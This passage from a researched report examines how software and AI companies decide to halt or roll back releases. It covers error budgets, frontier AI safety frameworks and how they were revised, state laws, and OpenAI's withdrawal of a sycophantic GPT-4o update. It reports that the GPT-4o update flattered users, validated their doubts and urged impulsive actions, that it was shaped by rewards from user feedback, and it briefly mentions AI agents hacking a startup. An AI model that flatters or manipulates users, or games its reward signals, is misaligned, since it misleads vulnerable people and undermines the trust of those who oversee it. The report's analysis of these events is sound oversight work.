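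For example, each group might receive 50,000 requests in an hour. The old version fails on 100 of them and the new one on 250. If the team has set the limit at twice the old version's failures, the new version has exceeded it. The system stops widening the release, alerts the engineer on call and sends all traffic back to the old version. The engineer can investigate once users no longer see the fault. A team can also set a lower limit that only triggers an alert, for cases where it wants a human to look first. If the system checks every few minutes, both limits have to allow for the false alarms that repeated checks produce.

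This design removes several opportunities for escalation. Software makes the decision instead of someone with a launch to defend, and the engineer doesn't have to persuade an executive before the rollback starts. The figures come from the servers, so nobody has to record bad news about their own work. Reversing the release is also routine, and the team can try again the next day, whereas a loan officer who downgrades a borrower leaves a lasting mark on their own record.

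People can still get around the system by raising the limit, leaving out an awkward measure, or switching off the check for an urgent release. Rollback can also fail, for instance if the new version has saved data in a form that the old one can't read. A company that relies on automatic rollback therefore needs to test it before a real fault appears.

Microsoft engineers describe a similar method called controlled rollout. The company releases a new version to successively larger groups of users, known as rings, and runs an A/B test within each ring. Without such a test, the team would have to compare a ring's results with its results from before the release, and could mistake normal variation between days of the week for a fault. The first rings may contain employees and enthusiastic volunteers, who can differ from later users in how they use the product and which problems they tolerate.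 A good result in an early ring is therefore a reason to widen the release and test again, but it does not guarantee a good result among later users.

### Error budgets

Automatic rollback deals with one faulty version, but a service can also become unreliable through many small faults, none bad enough to cross a limit. Google handles this with an error budget. The team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. If the service receives 10 million requests in that period, 10,000 can fail before it misses the target. Those 10,000 failures are the budget, and any release that causes errors uses some of it.

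Under an example policy that Google has published, a team that exceeds its error budget must halt all changes and releases, except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent problems, until the service is back within its target. The policy allows exceptions, for instance when a company-wide network fault used up the budget, and the chief technology officer settles disagreements.

The freeze stops new releases but doesn't remove a faulty version that users already have. Its main advantage is that nobody has to prove that the next release is bad, which avoids Adner and Levinthal's problem of proving failure. Even if the developers are right that their new version is sound, they have to wait because the service has already failed too often. The policy also gives developers a reason to care about reliability before the freeze, because errors today may delay a feature they want to launch next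 week.

Under Google's policy, a freeze caused by other releases can also block a sound one. Google accepts this drawback to have a rule that is hard to dispute. The exceptions still leave some room for dispute, since a team that wants to launch can try to show that someone else caused the errors. Having an executive outside the team settle the matter is better than letting the team decide, but that executive may also want the launch.

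An outsider can't judge how well teams keep to such a policy from the published document alone, because a company that freezes releases every month and one that always makes an exception could publish the same text. The outsider would need to know how many releases the limits had stopped, how often staff had overridden the limits or changed them shortly before a launch, and what happened next.

### Harms that the limits miss

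Automatic limits work well for crashes and delays because these are common enough to count, appear soon after the release and are plainly bad. The chatbot harms that cause the most concern often have none of these features. An error budget would not have caught the flattering answers from the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, because those requests would have counted as successful.

Rare harms are difficult to detect even when a company knows how to recognise them. Suppose an old chatbot contributes to a serious crisis for 1 in 200,000 users a month, and a new version doubles this to 1 in 100,000. If the company gives the new version to 1 million people, it should expect about 10 crises among them in a month, compared with 5 in an equally large group using the old version. A difference of that size could easily be chance. If the rollout stage lasts only a day, there will probably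 be no crisis in either group. At full release to 500 million users, the new version would contribute to 2,500 more crises a month than the old one.

In practice, the problem is worse, because the company won't see most of these cases. Some people never report them, and others tell a doctor, a lawyer or a newspaper months later. It may be impossible to tell whether the chatbot contributed. A team could instead measure something more common, such as how often the chatbot encourages a delusion in a sample of conversations. This would give it enough cases to compare, but the limit would then depend on whoever decides what counts as encouraging a delusion and labels the conversations. If the launch team does this, it is in much the same position as the loan officers who rated their own borrowers.

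Longer rollout stages would reveal more of the harms that take time to appear. Companies could reserve longer stages for changes that affect how a chatbot behaves with vulnerable people, and release a faster version of the same model on the usual schedule.

### Why a company's own records can mislead

Teams don't choose at random which releases to stop, so comparing stopped releases with continued ones doesn't show how good their decisions were. If teams with automatic rollback have fewer serious incidents, the cause may be the rollback or the care that led them to install it.

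Overrides are especially easy to misread. Suppose 100 releases breach a company's limits for rollback, and staff override the limits for 40 of them and roll back the other 60. If 36 of the 40 turn out to be sound, the staff seem to have been right 90% of the time. But if 54 of the 60 releases they rolled back were also sound, that is 90% too, and the staff did no better than chance at choosing which alarms to override. The company may never discover this, because it withdrew those 60 releases before anyone could see how they would have turned out.

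A company that makes thousands of small, reversible changes a year could run an experiment to learn how often teams continue past a limit and how often they are right to do so, at least for faults it can measure. It could randomly assign some low-risk releases to automatic rollback and leave the others to the launch team, with the same limits for both. Afterwards it could test the withdrawn versions more thoroughly, away from users, to see which were faulty.

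## What AI companies' safety frameworks promise about stopping

A limit on failures, like the ones used for software releases, can't work for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon, because the company would have to wait for an attack before the limit applied. Several AI companies therefore base the limits in their safety frameworks on what a model can do.

These rules are known as if-then commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold, then the company will take a stated step, such as holding the release until it has better safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped write the policies he discusses, recalls developing the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. One aim was to create urgency, since a company that had said it would be unsafe to train a model without certain safeguards would hurry to build them.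 An if-then commitment could therefore work without causing a pause, as long as staff believed that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

Suppose a company makes this promise: "If our safety team finds that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until outside testers have tried for two weeks to get past its safeguards and failed, unless a rival's model already offers the same help."

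One trigger for stopping is a model's ability to guide a novice. Most triggers are vague, which makes it easy to dispute whether a model has met them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that eight of twelve companies had few or no numerical thresholds and relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". One of the few numerical thresholds was OpenAI's for AI that improves AI, set at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

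In the example, the safety team judges whether the model has met the trigger, but at real companies top executives usually make the final judgement. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive makes it with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework. The two are in a similar position to the loan officers who rated their own borrowers, except that other people write the reports they rely on.

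The company must withhold the release but can keep training the model and using it internally. It can resume the release only after two weeks of failed attacks. None of the twelve companies had a measurable standard of this kind for its release safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get past them succeed. Without one, people who want to launch can argue that the safeguards are good enough whenever the delay becomes painful.

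The exception for a rival's model seems reasonable, since holding back a release protects few people if attackers can use the rival's model instead. But the company would have to assess a model it may know little about, and it would benefit from concluding that the rival's model is just as dangerous.

### How twelve companies scored

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In December 2025 they published an assessment of the twelve companies that had kept a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish a safety framework. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 25% means the framework covers the criterion only partly and with limited information, and 50% means it gives decent information but has important gaps.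 One researcher scored each area, and others checked the scores. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best available text on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy to put development on hold if its safeguards fell short, until they met the required standard. The best four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. The four appear to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, whose wording Stelling and colleagues go on to discuss:

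- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest capability threshold, but did not address withdrawing a model.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models and mentioned withdrawal as a last resort. Its wording on deployed models was weaker, for example that it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk.
- Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the attacks it had described.
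- xAI, the maker of Grok, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

xAI could do nothing at all and still keep to that wording, so it is generous to give it the same score as OpenAI's. The scale has no steps between 25%, 50% and 75%, which means that quite different promises can end up level. Nor is a score of 50% an estimate of how likely the company is to stop. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

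Companies did much better at describing how they would decide. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for approving or refusing development and deployment. Most of these frameworks are therefore clearer about who will make the decision than about what result would oblige those people to stop.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky defended these frameworks as early drafts. He argued that a company should publish a rough version, try it and fix the problems, much as it would with a product. He suggested that critics judge a framework less by its rigor than by how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. By that standard, the low scores are unsurprising. But a company would also use frequent revisions to escape a limit that had become inconvenient, so the content of the revisions matters as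 much as their number.

### Halting, withholding and withdrawing

A promise to withhold a release mainly addresses misuse by customers, while a promise to halt development addresses dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model, misuse by staff or the model acting against the company's wishes. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At its "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. Its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

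Promises to withdraw a released model are the weakest, although they matter most when a warning sign appears late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains none. Nine of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less for monitoring new kinds of risk after release, and a company that doesn't look for new risks will rarely find a reason to withdraw a model.

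| Company and date of text | Trigger | Promised action | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals all have strong safeguards | Delay development and deployment as needed | No promised delay if a close rival has weak safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability | Withhold the release at High; halt development at Critical | Leadership can accept the remaining risk |
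| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "Critical Capability Level" | Review the safeguards, with no clear promise to halt | Can count how little risk the model adds to that from rivals |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would "uniquely enable" an attack | Stop development if safeguards fail | Does not apply if another model already enables the attack |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Material and unjustifiable" risks | "May" shut the system down temporarily | The company can choose not to act |

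The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI texts date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but on 1 September it still judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

All these promises concern extreme harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy addresses risks such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in a few hundred users would fall far short of either definition, so these frameworks would not require a team handling such complaints to stop.

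### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped the tests specified in advance. Staff would instead have to make the case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling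 Policy* on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that whether the promise applied now depended on the personal judgement of two executives, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan. Fixed tests do go out of date quickly in this field, but a model's result on one is much easier for other people to check than an executive's overall impression.

The next dispute was over a promise to set limits early. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would define its fourth level of safeguards, including early-warning tests, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having published those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and pointed to the 2024 revision. Anthropic added, correctly, that its current policy set capability thresholds for the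 fourth level, but the original promise would have fixed the tests before a more capable model gave anyone a reason to want easier ones.

The largest change came in 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it gave up the promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The timing would also fit a company loosening a limit as it got close, and Anthropic acknowledged that the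 situation it described had not yet arisen.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Neither promise applies if, for example, two rivals also have highly capable models and one of those rivals has poor safeguards. This may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic is also free to continue if it has poor evidence about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's procedure for security alerts requires staff to pause if they can't show that an alert is false.

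Anthropic's earlier policy already had an exception for rivals. If another developer had a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little risk. Its promise to stop used to apply unless a rival was careless, and now applies only if Anthropic is ahead or its rivals are all careful. In April 2026, the company clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Since any company is free to pause, this does little to help outsiders predict what Anthropic will do.

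Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had invited people to hold it to account. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by an AI company worthless. But an earlier critic, discussing *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had argued that the old policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice. If so, the 2026 revision mostly removed a false impression. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, worry that other companies will weaken their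 commitments too, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is sound within limits. In decision theory terms, a pause that rivals ignore prevents less harm and loses more, which raises the threshold for stopping. But the company makes this calculation itself, and it profits from going ahead. Version 3.0 partly addresses this. If the argument that Anthropic adds little to the existing risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review.

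The trigger has also changed. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July 2026, Anthropic had specified that faster progress would count only if AI had plausibly caused much of it and the trend pointed to further acceleration. A steady pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic explained that a steady trend might just continue, while the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, but its current policy requires a delay only if one of the conditions about rivals also holds.

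### Changes at Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI

In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify a deployment by how little risk the model would add to that from competitors' models, which it had not done in version 2.0. It made some thresholds vaguer too. One had been AI that accelerated AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, and Google DeepMind changed this to AI that accelerated it substantially "from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

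Such comparisons can mislead companies as a group even when each company makes them honestly. Suppose five companies have models that would give attackers the same help. Each can correctly say that withholding its own model would make almost no difference, because attackers could use one of the other four. If all five reason this way, they will release their models, although together they could have denied attackers the help. Stelling and colleagues also report the opposite concern from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasons for rules that bind every developer, which Anthropic recommends.

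xAI's draft safety framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The original thresholds may have been badly chosen, but without an explanation, nobody outside xAI can tell whether it removed them for that reason or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

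OpenAI has said that it is making its safety rules stricter. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company says it is rewriting them because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. It is adding more monitoring, building in safeguards earlier in development and requiring tougher ones when it scales up the later stages of training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the monitoring at about 20%, which suggests that the changes go beyond wording. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed with the affected work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

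It is less clear who at OpenAI will judge whether a model has reached a threshold. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What the state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

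New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

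None of these requirements obliges a company to hold, pause or withdraw a model. California's law comes closest, because a company that breaks its own promise to stop could be fined. But the company writes the promise, so it can lower its legal risk by promising less. The fine is also small compared with the revenue lost to a delay, and bad publicity might deter a company more. If a new model would earn $5 million a day, holding it for two months would forgo about $300 million, or 300 times the maximum fine for one violation.

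Companies may also keep their strongest promises out of the documents they write for regulators. Anthropic deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for practices that go beyond the law. It is unclear whether a regulator could enforce a promise to halt that appears only in a voluntary document.

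### Promises and conduct

Companies do not always do what their frameworks promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests and limits, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, but Anthropic itself decided how serious the missed deadline was and what the new one should be.

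A company can also be stricter than its framework. Some may have careful internal rules that their lawyers prefer not to publish, and one that has promised nothing may still stop at the first bad result. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell these companies from ones that write good policies and ignore them. Even an audit may not show whether a company makes the right decisions. The yearly outside review that Anthropic commissions, for example, only checks whether the company followed its procedures. To learn whether a company's staff will stop, one has to look at what they did when a model reached a threshold or users began to complain.

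## Case reports of chatbot features withdrawn after complaints

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that some of its own testers had doubts about, then reversed it within days. The company described the decision in unusual detail, and reporters later interviewed many of the people involved.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had released it in May 2024 and since updated its personality and helpfulness several times. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and more weight on user feedback.

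The change to user feedback seems to have mattered most. In the last stage of training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers to sample prompts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

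In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to A/B test on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

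OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the new version, and some of them thought it felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy to check this impression against, and its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, had not yet become part of the launch process. The automated evaluations and the A/B test both looked good, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update because of these doubts alone. It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

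OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, finished the next day, and then spent two days monitoring usage and feedback. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. By late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), every user had an older version.

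OpenAI quickly withdrew the new version once users complained, and there is little sign that the company became more committed to it after launch. Stopping was easy, though, because the earlier version still worked, hardly anyone had come to depend on the new one, and public ridicule gave the company a self-interested reason to act.

OpenAI rolled out the update too quickly for its monitoring to protect many people. It finished giving the update to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users before its two days of monitoring began. If it had stopped at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the new version, probably enough to produce the same complaints.

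### Why the testers' doubts counted for less

OpenAI's explanation is that it had positive numbers in favor of the update and subjective impressions against it. But the numbers were weak evidence about this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. A model that had learned to flatter users could therefore do well on the test by flattering them. In the earlier worked example, a good A/B result was only weak evidence. Here, it may even have been more likely for a sycophantic version than for a sound one, in which case it should have made the team more suspicious.

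The people running the launch also had reason to care about those numbers, and the testers had no comparable figure to offer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

Some staff had apparently raised the underlying problem before. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a blog post by ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal article that says OpenAI trained GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way had improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers therefore kept using the method, although some colleagues had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe. If the article is right, the model's popularity made the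 warning easier to dismiss.

The accounts differ on how specific the testers' concerns were. In its post, OpenAI acknowledged earlier discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o but said that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate the user and prolong the conversation, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

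Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test report. Both also come from people with something to protect. OpenAI had its reputation to defend and, by the time the newspaper's article appeared, faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Former employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. The clarity of those warnings matters because it is easier to test for a named fault than to act on a vague sense that something is off.

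OpenAI could have held the update for a week or two to measure sycophancy, though it presented the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it. This was feasible because Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. The results would have been worth waiting for because a bad score could have changed the decision.

None of this proves that attachment to the update biased the decision, since a newcomer who trusted A/B tests too much could have made the same mistake. It would help to know how often OpenAI's testers feel that a new version is slightly off. If they feel this about most updates, including good ones, their doubts in April were weak evidence, even though they look right in hindsight.

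### The version that came back

The rollback from HH returned users to a late-March version, called GG inside the company, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI knew that the fault was older than HH, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that weekend that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because earlier versions lacked its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

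An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The senders had been having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which they felt understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of psychological distress, so the company could not tell how common these conversations were.

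Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update cannot account for most of these cases, because it lasted only a few days and GPT-4o remained the default for months afterwards. A count of cases can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis without the chatbot. The same is true of OpenAI's later estimate that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

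OpenAI reversed the absurd flattery within days, but the milder sycophancy that had prompted the emails in March stayed in the default model until August.

### OpenAI's promise to block launches

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for faults such as deception mainly tracked the company's overall progress. In its post about the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on rough measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add a sycophancy test to the launch process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version first.

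OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published when the model launched in August, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 a score of 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so GPT-5 may have improved more on the company's test than in ordinary conversation. The A/B tests give some reassurance because they sampled answers to real users.

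OpenAI tested for sycophancy again when it made GPT-5 friendlier in response to complaints that it was too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user's post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's announcement that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance.

This is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. It is much weaker evidence on whether the company would hold a launch because of a tester's unease that no test had captured. The system card also doesn't give a sycophancy score that would have blocked GPT-5. On two other tests, for threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, the standard version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI launched it despite these results, noting that another of its models had a similar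 score on the hate-speech test and that reviewers considered the failures on the other test low severity. Those may be sound reasons, and holding GPT-5 would have kept users on the more sycophantic GPT-4o.

The pressure that had favoured the April update continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Tangermann expects this to produce more sycophancy, but OpenAI could pair user feedback with better checks than it had in April.

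If OpenAI has blocked an update because testers disliked it, outsiders may not know about it. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is a later test of the promise.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Thousands of people protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the old model's return that Sunday, while Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) says the reversal came within 24 hours. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove a model that people relied on in their work. Only paying users could use the restored model.

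OpenAI had presented replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as an upgrade, not as the withdrawal of a harmful product. Still, GPT-5 was probably safer for vulnerable people. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By bringing GPT-4o back, OpenAI gave its paying users access to the riskier model.

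In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the days around the removal. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described practical dependence on it, such as a creative business built around its answers. Many people also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and Lai argues that this turned private disappointment into a protest about users' rights. However, Lai found only that complaints about choice and language about rights tended to occur together, so the complaints may not have caused the wider protest.

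The posts came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so they can't show what most users wanted. OpenAI had other information, including messages from subscribers, but a company that judges opposition by the volume of posts could easily overestimate it. The movement lasted longer than Lai's nine-day sample. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme and found that people also discussed notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready.

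OpenAI could have anticipated some of this. Users of Replika, an app that offers AI companions, grieved when its maker removed romantic features in 2023. A few days before GPT-5's launch, about 200 people attended a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had shut off after giving two months' notice.

The protests were evidence that withdrawal would hurt people, which raised F, the harm from stopping a good release. They were also partly evidence of dependence. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use need not have caused those outcomes, because lonely people may use a chatbot more. But if a model harms some people by making them depend on it, the same people may protest hardest against its withdrawal, so a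 company can't tell from the strength of the protest whether withdrawing the model was wrong.

### The final retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available after August. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that questions about GPT-4o dominated a public question session in late October. Altman replied that the model was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now.

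This is closer to a decision to continue despite bad news than anything that happened in April, though it was not necessarily biased. OpenAI may have judged that adults should be able to choose, or that a second sudden removal would hurt attached users more than a delay would. It also had paying customers to keep, and outsiders can't easily tell which of these motives drove the decision.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creativity people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in the announcement, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had cited it in internal meetings because the company found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

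The 0.1% figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new conversation. Even so, 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI handled the retirement more carefully this time. It had spent months adding ways to adjust the newer models' personalities, and staff had planned how to break the news respectfully. But it gave only 15 days' notice. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* notes that Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and Platformer had recommended several months, except where a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but this time OpenAI went ahead with it. The model stayed available through the interface developers use to build their own products,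 according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

Restricting a model to a small group before retiring it seems to have made the withdrawal easier. It also kept the model in use for another six months among the people who liked it most. A company withdrawing a harmful model could shorten such a transition by having a warmer replacement ready before removing the old one.

### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

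In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users on X were soon posting generated historical scenes in which people's race was plainly wrong. Google acknowledged the inaccuracies and within days, on 22 February, paused the generation of images of people, TIME reported. Gemini could still generate other images.

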